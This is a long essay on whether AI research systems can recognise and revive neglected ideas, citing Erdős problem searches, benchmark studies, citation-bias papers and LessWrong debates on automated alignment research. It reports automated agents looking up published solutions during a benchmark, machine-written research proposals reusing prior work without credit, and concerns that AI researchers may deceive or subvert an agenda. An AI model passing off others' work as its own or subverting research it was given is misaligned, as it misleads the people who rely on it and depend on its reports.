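As models get better at proving things, old solutions to easy problems become less useful. Barreto and Price got a proof of problem 333 without the 1977 paper, and probably more easily than they could have found the paper by hand. The old proof still settles who was first, and it can save a mathematician the time needed to check a new one. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that even experts may need a while to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

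### Testing a machine without hindsight

The Erdős searches don't show whether a machine could have recognised an important idea before people did. To test that, researchers have to make sure the machine has only what was known at some earlier date.

One of the more careful studies, *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), gave seven AI agents 40 mathematical problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026, with up to three hours for each attempt. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Without outside sources, no agent solved more than seven problems. The agents did no better overall when they could also search papers and web pages from before 6 January, when no one had yet solved the problems. With access to the live web, the best agent solved 27.

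The live web helped mainly because the solutions were on it. In 167 of the 181 successful attempts with web access, the agent had fetched a page with the published solution. Agents solved Erdős problem 152 in none of 28 attempts without the live web and in 11 of 14 attempts with it, each time after opening a page that linked to the proof. The older literature may have helped little only because Yao and colleagues had excluded every problem they knew had an earlier solution.

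Even without web access, a model may get answers from its training or from the problem files. AI systems had supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems in the larger collection from which the 40 came. A newer model from the same company might have learned something from that work, so Yao and colleagues also reported scores that excluded problems the company's AI had helped solve in this way and any problems solved before the model's training ended. This left 15 of the 40 problems for OpenAI's models, and the best score fell from seven to four. The problem files also needed cleaning, because at least 35 of the originals contained the answer and comments in 47 files hinted at it.

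The person running a test can also give away the answer by choosing what to ask. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* reports an experiment that used only medical articles from before 1986, when Swanson published his hypothesis. But the experiment's designers gave the program both "Raynaud's disease" and "fish oil" and asked for the connection. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, researchers have almost always judged such tools by whether they reproduce Swanson's early findings. That tests whether a tool can recover a link its designers already know about, but it doesn't measure how many worthless links they would have to read through to find a new one.

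In a similar example from physics, Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro to find hidden symmetries that he had recently discovered in an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. It had no access to his paper, and it wrongly answered that there were none. He then gave it the simpler equation for empty space, which it solved, and when he repeated the original question it found the symmetries. A physicist who didn't already know they existed might have accepted the first answer. In a milder version of this test, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first draft of a mathematics paper and asked it to strengthen the main theorem. It got about two thirds of the way to the result in the second draft, with a valid proof of its own. Bubeck also knew beforehand, from the second draft, that the theorem could be strengthened.

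The difficulty is worse for older ideas. Every current language model has been trained on text saying that Mendel was right, and instructing it to answer as if it were 1880 won't remove that knowledge. Researchers would need to train a model from scratch on text from before the chosen date. But digitised books often carry later introductions or the wrong year, and scanning errors can hide a text completely, as they did with the newspaper articles about Mendel. Libraries have also had more reason to digitise work that later became famous. A collection of old text might contain several copies of Mendel's paper and none of a hundred papers that were equally obscure at the time, so a model could identify the important paper by how often it appears rather than by its content.

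A convincing test would mix papers that later proved important with many that remain ignored, and ask the model to identify the important ones. In van Raan's physics data, about one paper in 2,100 awakened soon after ten quiet years. If a model picked out 90% of such papers and wrongly picked 1% of the others, a reader would have to go through about 24 papers to find each one that awakened, which would be well worth the effort. If the model wrongly picked 20% of the others instead, the reader would have to go through more than 450.

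### Results that answer no question yet

Together, these trials show that machines can find a published result that answers a stated question, even if the result is in another language or uses different terms. They offer much less evidence that machines can recognise an idea's value before anyone has asked the question it answers.

Much of the success with Erdős problems depended on people who had prepared the questions. Erdős chose questions worth asking, and Bloom collected them and clarified the ambiguous ones. A model then had an exact statement to search for, and a mathematician could check whether the paper it found implied that statement. Open discovery has neither advantage, which is partly why fish oil ranked 1,025th.

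In 1947 the mathematician Marshall Hall published a counterexample to a conjecture that Erdős posed only decades later, with a $1,000 prize. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025), which deals with that conjecture, raises the question of whether people can find other problems that were solved before anyone posed them. A machine could now look for them by comparing old theorems with Bloom's list of Erdős problems. In 1950 it would have had no such list, and no reason to prefer Hall's example to thousands of other small results from the same years.

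A searcher may also not know what to ask. Suppose a plant breeder in 1880 had a machine that could search every journal in Europe. He could have found Mendel's paper by asking why a trait that disappears in hybrids returns in a quarter of their offspring. But he would first have had to count enough plants to notice the proportion, and to suspect that it mattered. Having a machine find the paper would not have helped Correns in 1896, because he already had it and did not yet have crosses of his own to explain.

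## Which ideas AI research systems choose to pursue

Each search for a solution to an Erdős problem began with an exact question, so the machine only had to recognise an answer. An automated researcher that chooses its own direction also has to decide which old papers are worth reading and which ideas deserve an experiment. Even if it could find any scanned paper, it might still pursue the same few ideas that other researchers do.

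### References suggested from memory

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) examined which papers a language model favours by asking it what to cite. The researchers took 166 machine-learning papers that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, hid the references in the introductions, and asked GPT-4 to suggest a paper for each one. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers. These had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the papers originally cited, and the difference remained after allowing for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

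Part of this gap could come from leaving out the invented references. GPT-4 was more likely to invent a reference where the human authors had cited a little-known paper, so the real suggestions would lean towards famous work anyway. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, allowed for this. The researchers gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked for as many references as each paper had, about 275,000 in total. About 43% of the suggestions existed. For each paper, the researchers compared the suggestions that existed with an equal number of the paper's own most-cited references, and the suggestions still had more citations.

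About 90% of the real suggestions were among the top 10% most-cited papers of their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the references people had chosen. A paper that has averaged one citation a year for a decade would rarely appear in such a list, however relevant it was.

Newer models have the same tendency. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the median citation count of the real ones ranged from 359 to 1,132 across models, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. This comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people, because people also cite well-known papers more than the typical paper in their field. The two models with the lowest medians also invented the most references, so a low median does not necessarily mean that a model knows more obscure work.

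Between 77% and 92% of the real references were free to read, compared with 50% to 55% of the published literature. If the difference reflects which papers were available to train the models, free access might matter more for models than it did for the physiologists in the 2008 trial.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, studied which papers models cite and why. They masked citations in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacement sentences. The models cited popular and older papers too often, particularly when contrasting one piece of work with another, where people more often cite recent, niche papers. A neglected idea is often a rival to the accepted one, so people might mention it in the same kind of passage where models cite a famous paper instead.

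But the models also cited authors who were more distant in the coauthorship network, whereas people often cite their own circle. This could help outsiders, who in Azoulay and colleagues' study tended to stay out of a subfield until its leading scientist died. If the model also favours famous papers, though, it helps only outsiders who are already well known.

### Whether search tools would help

Both experiments by Algaba and colleagues tested what models recall without search tools. With a search engine, a model can find papers it would never recall. The researchers still expected search to have effects like those of earlier academic search engines and not to spread knowledge in new ways, but they did not test this.

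Whether search reduces the preference for famous papers probably depends on the question. Few papers answer "Does this integral stay finite along some path to infinity?" well, so an obscure one can be the best result. But thousands of papers match "How can we make a language model more honest?", and the system has to rank them before it reads any. If it ranks them by citation counts, or by the model's own impression of which papers matter, it will favor famous papers again.

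### Repetition and uncredited reuse

In 2024 Si and colleagues had experts review research proposals written by people and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could search for related papers. The experts judged the model's proposals more novel. But Gupta and Pruthi (2025) report in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* that of the 4,000 ideas the model generated for each topic, only about 200 remained after software removed near-duplicates. When they ran the same system for 500 ideas per topic, 138 remained. The topics differed between the two runs, but the comparison suggests that the last 3,500 ideas added only about 60 distinct ones.

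Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to presume copying and search for the sources, whereas the reviewers in 2024 were not looking for copying. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist. In 12 of the 50 (24%), they found substantial uncredited reuse, which the researchers whose work had been reused confirmed. Including cases where those researchers could not be reached, the share was 36%. In seven of the confirmed cases, the proposed method matched an existing one step by step. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

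All 50 documents were machine-written, so these figures can't show whether people's proposals would do better under the same scrutiny. The authors who confirmed the copying had some interest in claiming credit, but anyone can compare the proposals with their sources. Two of the four examples from the 2024 study were among the confirmed cases.

The system tried to catch such copying by having Claude search for similar papers, compare each proposal with the ten closest and discard any that matched. This removed only about 1% of the proposals. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes another automated research system, reports that three plagiarism detectors found no plagiarism in the abstracts of its best papers. This is weak evidence that the papers are original, because Gupta and Pruthi found common detection tools inadequate when they had GPT-4o deliberately paraphrase the ideas of published papers.

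Uncredited reuse could revive a neglected idea while hiding where it came from. Suppose a model had learned Horn's note about the salt that stops glass clouding, and proposed the salt to the lens maker as its own idea. He would get clear glass without knowing to cite Horn. Her note would have contributed to the new work, so this would be a revival, but citation counts would not show an awakening. The lens maker would also miss any warning in the note about kinds of glass on which the salt fails. GPT-5's unattributed version of Noga Alon's proof may be an example of such reuse, though Alon's paper was less than three years old.

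The 24% is a rate of reuse, and the rate of revival must be lower, since many of the copied papers may have been well known. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that models favour incremental research over work that disrupts a field when they recommend references.

### Scientists who use AI

Larger-scale evidence comes from human scientists who have adopted AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered a narrower range of topics and prompted less follow-on work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards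 the areas richest in data and automates established fields more than it opens new ones.

If they are right, neglected ideas are at a disadvantage, because an approach that hardly anyone has pursued seldom has a large dataset. But the comparison can't establish that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive or had larger laboratories. A topic that suddenly gets good data may attract both AI tools and more researchers, in which case the field would have narrowed somewhat without AI. Giving AI tools to a random half of a group of scientists, regardless of topic, would separate these explanations. The papers also span several eras of AI, so the results partly describe people who used older software to analyse data, and don't directly show what a language model would choose to study.

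*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI scores higher on two measures of novelty and on short-term and long-term citations, though the results depend on how scientists use AI. This study is also correlational, and it misses uses of AI that don't appear in publication records. Its findings are compatible with the earlier one, although they seem to point the other way, because they concern individual papers and the earlier finding concerns the whole collection. If 50 chemists each apply a neural network to a different compound, all 50 papers may combine things nobody has combined before. But if the chemists previously worked on 50 unrelated problems, their work will still have become more similar.

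### Automated researchers on ten alignment failures

In a more direct test, from AI alignment, the systems chose the methods themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave automated researchers ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models. These included sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user), deception, power seeking and complying with disguised harmful requests. The model serving as the researcher was Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, and two of the three authors have ties to the company.

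For each failure, four software agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey, searched the web, ranked a few methods and wrote a short paper describing its choice before seeing any result. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the outcome, and the researchers could see one another's scores and code.

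Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has therefore closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve, so improving on only one benchmark was not enough. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, though a drop of about ten points could still pass. They also held out one benchmark for each failure, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten.

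For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The best machine method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The machine's result does not show that the machines had better ideas, because it was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while each human idea got one. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result. Chen and colleagues say they see it as evidence that machines can supply many promising methods, which people could refine, and not as a direct comparison.

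### How quickly the methods converged

The automated researchers proposed 1,601 methods, but most of the methods for any one failure were alike. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. It occurred even though the automated researchers had web access and a fresh survey throughout.

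Starting from different human ideas did not prevent it either. On disguised harmful requests, Chen and colleagues gave some teams one human idea to share and others five, one for each researcher. They sorted the resulting methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of recent methods in each family. H is 3 bits if all eight families are equally common and 0 if every method belongs to one. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one started at 1.5, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, every kind of team was near 0.4 bits, equivalent to using about 1.3 families equally. The extra ideas did not improve the scores.

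Some convergence is sensible, since a researcher should drop methods that work badly. On two of the failures, the systems switched to a different kind of training when it did better. But they tested each method after only half an hour of training, which favours methods that work quickly. A search that kept only the best-performing method at the time might have dropped neural networks in the 1990s.

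The instructions for the literature survey may also have steered the agents towards familiar work. One agent covered general training methods and another covered the "canonical papers" on the failure in question. The other two looked at its causes and at recent research on related topics. None was asked to find old proposals that few people had tried.

In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let an automated researcher test a proposal only if another model rated it surprising enough. On a scale of 100, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, slightly below the winning methods found without the filter. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the method found with the filter did much better than the one found without it on power seeking, but worse on sycophancy.

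Screening proposals for novelty does not pick out neglected work and may exclude some of it. The model that rated the proposals had to look for earlier papers that weakened their claims to novelty, and the top scores were for training signals that a literature search does not turn up. A faithful revival of a forgotten method could therefore score lower because someone had already published it.

The paper does not report whether any successful method came from a little-used earlier proposal. It describes one winner in detail, the best machine method for deception. Like the best human idea, this method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. Both built on papers published since 2023, so they seem to extend a current approach. Every proposal cites at least five earlier works, so someone could check how often other researchers had used the sources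 behind each winner.

### Ideas that have no benchmark

Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. Many unorthodox alignment agendas have no such benchmarks, because they concern an AI system's goals or the behavior of systems more capable than any that exist. The automated researchers in this experiment could not have tried such an agenda, since no method based on it would have received a score.

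When research has no score, somebody has to judge whether it is sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research depend on judgments that are hard to check. Automated work on them could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor other machines notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. If a machine took up a neglected agenda and reported success, it might therefore have found real merit in the agenda or only written a persuasive defence of it. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

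### Who sets the priorities now

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents now put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. But people "still set our research priorities", choose which ideas and results deserve more work, and make decisions about scaling up, pausing and releasing systems. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

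OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That share understates any influence the agents have on planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. An agent that summarises the literature for a researcher may also affect what she decides to do next. All these figures are OpenAI's own measurements, which it calls preliminary.

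If people choose an organisation's projects, running more agents will not change which agendas it considers unpromising. The agents might take up such an agenda only if someone asked them to, or if they had unassigned time and computing power. Chen and colleagues gave their machines more freedom, but people still chose the failures, the benchmarks and the limits on training.

### What cheap effort could change

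Scientists often leave an idea untested because the test would cost too much for such a small chance of success. Automated researchers could make some of these tests worthwhile by lowering the cost. Chen and colleagues estimated that running one costs about $4 an hour, excluding the graphics processor, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. If an unpopular idea takes eight hours to test and has one chance in 1,000 of producing something worth $100,000, the test is worth $100 on average. That is less than the $1,200 cost of a person's time but more than the $32 cost of running an automated researcher.

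OpenAI makes a general version of this argument in *The work now within reach*, saying that more capable models make more work practical for customers. Its examples are business tasks, such as fixing a process that used to take too much of a specialist's time, so they are only an analogy for neglected research.

Cheap labour also makes it cheaper to try one more variant of a popular method, and most of the automated researchers' 1,601 attempts were variants of this kind. Processors remain expensive, and OpenAI expects that computing power may limit research more as other obstacles shrink. An unpopular idea would then have to compete for processors even if labour were nearly free. This competition would matter less for half-hour tests on small models than for studies of failures that appear only after a large model has worked for days.

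Researchers could test neglected proposals the way Chen and colleagues tested human ideas, by telling the machines to carry out each one faithfully before changing or abandoning it. They could try this with 30 old, rarely cited proposals and compare the results with runs that start from current ones. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours cost at most $960 in model fees, so 30 such runs would cost under $30,000, plus the cost of the processors. Somebody would still have to pick 30 proposals detailed enough for a machine to carry out.

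## The case for writing alignment agendas that AI could resume

An AI can carry out a neglected proposal only if somebody has written it down in enough detail, which takes time that researchers could spend on other work. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that this time is well spent, even on alignment research that people have no chance of finishing before powerful AI arrives. He posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, and the main objections come from the comments on his post.

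### Nesov's argument

If AI systems can do most research within a few years, a theory that needs decades of human work looks like a waste of time. Nesov thinks otherwise, for these reasons:

1. When automated researchers arrive, people will be able to hand them any research direction that somebody has already described clearly. Research done now adds to those directions, even if it is far from finished.
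2. People can direct an AI system along a line of research better if they already understand it well. Partial progress, including progress in clearing up confused questions, therefore makes better prompts.
3. Without unfinished agendas to hand over, people would have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

He concludes that it is reasonable to work on things with "no hope at all of becoming practical for decades" by human effort alone.

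This argument doesn't require AI to arrive late or current safety work to be useless. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* relies on the premise that current safety work is useless, though its author doesn't accept it.

The third step is the most robust because it concerns what the AI works on rather than what it knows. GPT-5.2 proved Erdős problem 333 without help from the 1977 paper, so a capable enough system may gain little from old results. But Barreto and Price still chose the list of problems, and an AI that could work out a whole agenda for itself might never decide to do so.

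However, Nesov's argument supports almost any agenda, good or bad. One commenter asked whether it covered a proposal to emulate a human brain without scanning one. Another replied that the key is still to tell good ideas from bad, and the argument gives no way to do that.

### Agent foundations

Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents and how they make decisions, where an agent is anything that acts to bring about what it wants. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* describes the field as an attempt to clear up fundamental confusions about such agents. Some researchers think alignment requires this. They hope to prove what every safe system must do and what none could do, whatever it is made of, and then use the results to design a safe system.

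In textbook decision theory, an agent lists its possible actions, works out the average value of each and picks the best. This treats the agent as standing outside the world it acts on, like a chess player looking down at the board. An AI system, however, is part of its world. It runs on a computer it might alter, and people may predict its choices by running a copy of it.

An AI may also write its own successor. If the successor is more intelligent, the first system can't check all its reasoning in advance, but it needs some grounds to trust that the successor will keep the same goals. Work on this problem is called "tiling agents" because each agent should pass its goals to the next, like a repeating tile pattern. The field is small. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of AI safety research in 2025, lists ten papers on agent foundations and four on tiling agents.

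Alex Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* contrasts the field with math and science. Mathematicians can choose axioms that describe nothing real, and scientists can test a theory against observations. Agent foundations is meant to describe real minds, but many of those minds don't exist yet, so its researchers can't easily test their theories. Nesov contrasts agent foundations with two kinds of research that could be useful sooner: interpretability, which examines what happens inside a language model, and AI control, which tries to prevent harm from systems that may be untrustworthy.

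### Who would run the agenda

Nikola Jurkovic replied that an AI company's agents will pursue an agenda only if the company's leaders choose it or defer to agents that choose it. Otherwise, he wrote, the work will probably be wasted. He therefore wants researchers to focus on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would reduce risk. Good credentials might also get them hired to supervise the agents.

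John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought company leaders would hardly matter, because no company keeps a large lead for long and outsiders can run any agenda as long as one leading company sells access to its models. In his view, researchers should be learning to use AI systems productively.

Lucas Teixeira pointed out that the companies also control most of the computing power. Once AI can automate research, he expects them to use more of that power on their own projects than they sell to the public. He thinks outsiders would still make progress, but that being faster than today would not be enough, because alignment research has to keep pace with work that makes AI more capable. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research, and thought that selling access would remain good business for at least some companies.

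Thane Ruthenis described how the public could lose access to the most capable AI models. A company might withhold a model because it was useful for cyberattacks, or because it could run a business by itself and the company would earn more by using it than by selling access. The company might also sell only to large, vetted customers, at prices like the $20,000 a month then rumoured for some OpenAI models. If progress accelerated, a public model 90 days behind the best might trail it by as much as GPT-2 trailed GPT-4.

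Outsiders still had access in 2026, though sometimes only briefly. In *Fable on Legibility* (2026), on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, a scholar who had two weeks of access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, doubted whether it would be affordable afterwards. This is one person's experience, but it fits Ruthenis's worry about price better than his worry about a complete ban.

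How much computing power matters depends on the agenda. In their largest experiments, Chen and colleagues gave each of twelve automated researchers eight processors for a week, about 16,000 processor-hours in all. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that would cost $32,000, which a funded group could pay but most individuals could not. A system looking for a proof needs no such experiments, though a company could still pay to run far more copies of it than an individual could.

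Jurkovic is probably right about work inside companies, since OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Those people may be hard to win over, because *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists no public alignment agenda for the company. But one enthusiast with an AI subscription could start work on a theoretical agenda, so the leaders' indifference would not necessarily end it.

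### Cost, error and self-interest

Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, estimated that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-term research by "probably a factor of 10". He agreed that giving a future AI half a paper on decision theory is better than giving it nothing. But time spent on theory can't be spent on governance or the safety of current systems.

He did not say how he reached the figure, and it would not settle the question even if it were right. Suppose a year of theory would be worth 100 units if people had time to finish it, but is now worth ten. It is still better than other work worth five units, though worse than work worth 20. The alternatives also differ between people, because someone good at proving theorems may not be much use at monitoring language models.

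His objection is much stronger against continuing the research than against writing up what already exists, because a write-up might take two weeks and more research might take two years. Nesov wants researchers to make as much partial progress as possible, so he has to defend the extra time. Someone could reject his view and still think that spending two weeks writing up abandoned work is worthwhile.

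Charbel-Raphaël also warned that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas in the AI's research. He would rather give future systems less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, teams started with five different ideas but soon converged on a single family of methods, so the starting ideas did not become entrenched. But every attempt received a score, which the systems could use to identify approaches that worked better. A mistaken assumption could survive much longer in a theory that has no score.

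Finally, he suspected motivated reasoning, because people who have spent years on theory want to believe it still matters. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't identify an error in it. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, thought the critics were too confident in a single forecast. He argued that even if an early form of general AI arrives soon, systems far beyond human ability might take much longer, and making the early systems safe would not necessarily make the later ones safe.

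### Whether people could trust the results

Several commenters doubted that an AI would do the work honestly. Kabir Kumar objected that the plan assumes a system that can carry out long research but has little tendency to pursue its own goals. Someone else replied that current systems already fit this description. A commenter called Haiku wrote that the AI meant to help would itself be misaligned, and that the argument mainly makes researchers feel better about what they already do.

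Untrustworthy AI would undermine any automated alignment research, including research that the AI had chosen for itself. According to *Human Guided Agentic Research*, agents that lack human taste and unwritten knowledge will make small departures from what people want that add up over long runs, and at worst the agents may try to subvert the research agenda. A written agenda at least gives people something to compare the work with, so they can notice departures more easily.

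Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating an AI's alignment research by its output and evaluating it by the process that produced it, such as the AI's training. In agent foundations, part of the output is easy to judge because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, though not whether the definitions capture what people mean by an agent or a goal. A dishonest or careless AI could therefore prove a true theorem about the wrong thing. Definitions that people wrote and debated beforehand make this less likely, although they may be wrong too.

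Another commenter on Nesov's post concluded that the most important thing to prepare is a way to verify an approach. He thought people should avoid giving AI work that is hard to explain or judge, because they have less reason to assume good faith from an AI than from a human colleague. Manheim agreed that the standard should be higher for AI but still thought such work was worth attempting with it.

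### Why ideas wait, and what speed would change

Faster research would shorten only some of the delays in recognizing neglected ideas. Michael Polanyi's theory of gases on solid surfaces was revived only after physicists developed a new account of cohesion and somebody then reconsidered the theory despite its bad reputation. Automated physicists might have developed that account sooner, but if they had chosen their topics by reputation, as people did, they would not have shortened the delay that followed.

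A simple formula separates the two effects. Let W be the work an agenda needs, in researcher-years, C the work that the whole field can do in a year, and s the share of it that goes to the agenda. The agenda then takes

T = W / (s · C)

years. With W = 50, C = 1,000 and s = 1%, it takes five years. If automation raises C tenfold, it takes six months. But if the machines prefer popular approaches and s falls to 0.1%, it takes five years again, and if s is zero it never finishes.

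When complementary knowledge is missing, W includes the work of finding it, and speed helps if machines can do that work. Faster thinking could not have mapped the sea floor for Wegener's supporters, because ships had to cross the oceans. Agent foundations may lack mathematics that machines could supply quickly, or it may lack observations that machines could not supply because the agents to be observed do not exist yet. The theory might also be wrong, and then speed would only help people find that out sooner.

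Most sleeping beauties went unrecognized until somebody came across them. Nesov instead imagines people deliberately giving an agenda to an AI, which raises s directly and avoids the AI's bias toward famous papers. This works only while the agenda has a supporter who can use the AI. Once its last supporter moves on, somebody has to discover the agenda like any other neglected text, which is unlikely.

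### Whether there would be enough time

The handover has to happen while AI can do useful research and people can still decide how to build the next systems. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that this window would be short in the cases that worry Nesov's readers. If AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, Forethought expects little time to use controlled AI labour before AI far surpasses people. If full automation comes in 2035 or 2045, it expects slower progress afterwards and more time to use that labour. So Nesov's argument matters most when timelines are short, but that is also when an AI is least likely to have time to finish the agenda. Forethought thinks that detailed plans based on today's techniques are most valuable on short timelines, which supports Charbel-Raphaël.

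Partial automation may begin earlier. In a spring forecast, David Africa (2026) expected AI to manage four- or five-day tasks by April 2027 in his moderate case. Researchers could then delegate open-ended experiments but not a full cycle of research. In his fastest case, the tasks would last 15 to 18 days and researchers would mostly be managing AIs. In the moderate case, people would still have to frame the questions, so a well-framed agenda would be useful even though AI could not yet take it over completely.

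Whether the window is long enough also depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose an agenda needs S years of steps that each depend on the one before, and P years of work that can be divided. With n copies of an AI that works v times as fast as a person, the time is

T = S/v + P/(n · v)

If S = 5, P = 15, v = 10 and n = 100, the agenda takes a little over six months. Two years of human progress on the sequential steps would cut this by about ten weeks, while two years on the divisible part would cut it by less than a day.

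So some kinds of partial progress are more worth making than others. Running many similar experiments now would hardly help later AI systems, while settling a definition that everything else depends on might help a great deal. Even then, a result that takes six months comes too late if people decide how to build the next system after three. According to Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet argue that alignment theory and guarantees should come before AI begins to improve itself. If they are right, a theory that arrives during a rapid takeoff may be too late, even if it is sound.

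### Singular learning theory as a precedent

Singular learning theory is the best-known recent example of an older body of theory adopted by alignment researchers, including Daniel Murfet. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had spent decades developing the theory, which applies algebraic geometry to statistics. He worked out what changes when a model violates standard statistical theory's assumption that different parameter settings produce different behavior. Neural networks violate this assumption because many settings of their weights can have exactly the same effect.

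One of his results shows how strongly data favour one region of settings over another. Up to smaller terms, a region's score is

F ≈ n · L + λ · log n

and the data favour the region with the lower F. Here n is the number of data points, L is the average error in the region and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of the region's complexity. In an ordinary model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

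Suppose one region has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has L = 0.49 and λ = 30. The first region is simpler and is favoured initially, but the second gains 0.01 with every data point and overtakes it at about 20,000 points. Such switches suggest that networks may learn in stages, and alignment researchers hope to use the theory to detect what a network learns and when. But the formula describes an idealised kind of learning, and nobody has shown that ordinary training follows it in general.

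Murfet described the theory's uptake in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and an early study of how networks improve with scale had persuaded him that deep learning might deserve serious mathematics, so he looked for a way to study it with the tools he had. When he first opened Watanabe's book, he thought it must be "some kind of crazy theory" and put it away, but he eventually returned to it. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote to ask what the theory could say about alignment. Murfet overlooked the first email, and when Oldenziel persisted, Murfet answered that he didn't think the theory was useful for that.

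He changed his mind after reading more about alignment. By mid-2023 he had outlined a way to study how structure develops in networks, which he and others turned into a research programme called developmental interpretability. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Shaowei Lin, 2023) announced a two-week meeting on the subject that June. *Announcing Timaeus* described a new organisation that was soon working on it too.

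Statisticians had not neglected Watanabe's work. Murfet says that they have widely used one of his tools, a criterion for choosing between models, and that dozens of papers apply the theory to one family of models alone. But the community developing the theory was small and mostly in Japan. Deep learning researchers arguably did neglect it, since they had made less use of it even though Watanabe had neural networks in mind from the beginning. The alignment field is too young to have ignored it for decades. Its adoption there was mainly a transfer between fields, but it was also a revival, since Murfet worked directly from Watanabe's book.

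This example gives Nesov some support. A theory that had seemed irrelevant to alignment became useful to alignment researchers once somebody asked the right question, and they did not have to derive it again. But Watanabe had already proven his theorems, whereas Nesov is defending half-finished agendas. Watanabe and his students were also still working on the theory, and its uptake depended on a persistent correspondent and a mathematician with the right training.

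Even when researchers take up an idea, it may not succeed. In 2024 Murfet said it was hard to say exactly how singular learning theory would help with alignment, and *SLT for AI Safety* presents the theory as a starting point for understanding what networks learn.

### A slogan and a resumable agenda

Suppose that a researcher called Varga spends a year trying to design an AI that accepts being switched off, then gives up. She might leave behind one sentence: "An AI that is unsure what we want will let us switch it off." Or she might write a page like this:

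- Problem: An AI is about to act, and a person can stop it. When does the AI do better by leaving the person free to do so?
- Assumptions: The AI aims at what is good for the person but is unsure what that is. With probability q the action is bad and worth −20, and otherwise it is worth 10. Stopping is worth 0. The person makes the wrong decision with probability e.
- Partial result: Acting without asking is worth 10 − 30q on average. As long as this is positive, leaving the person free to stop the action is better if e < 2q/(1 + q). With q = 0.2, the AI defers to anyone who is wrong less than a third of the time.
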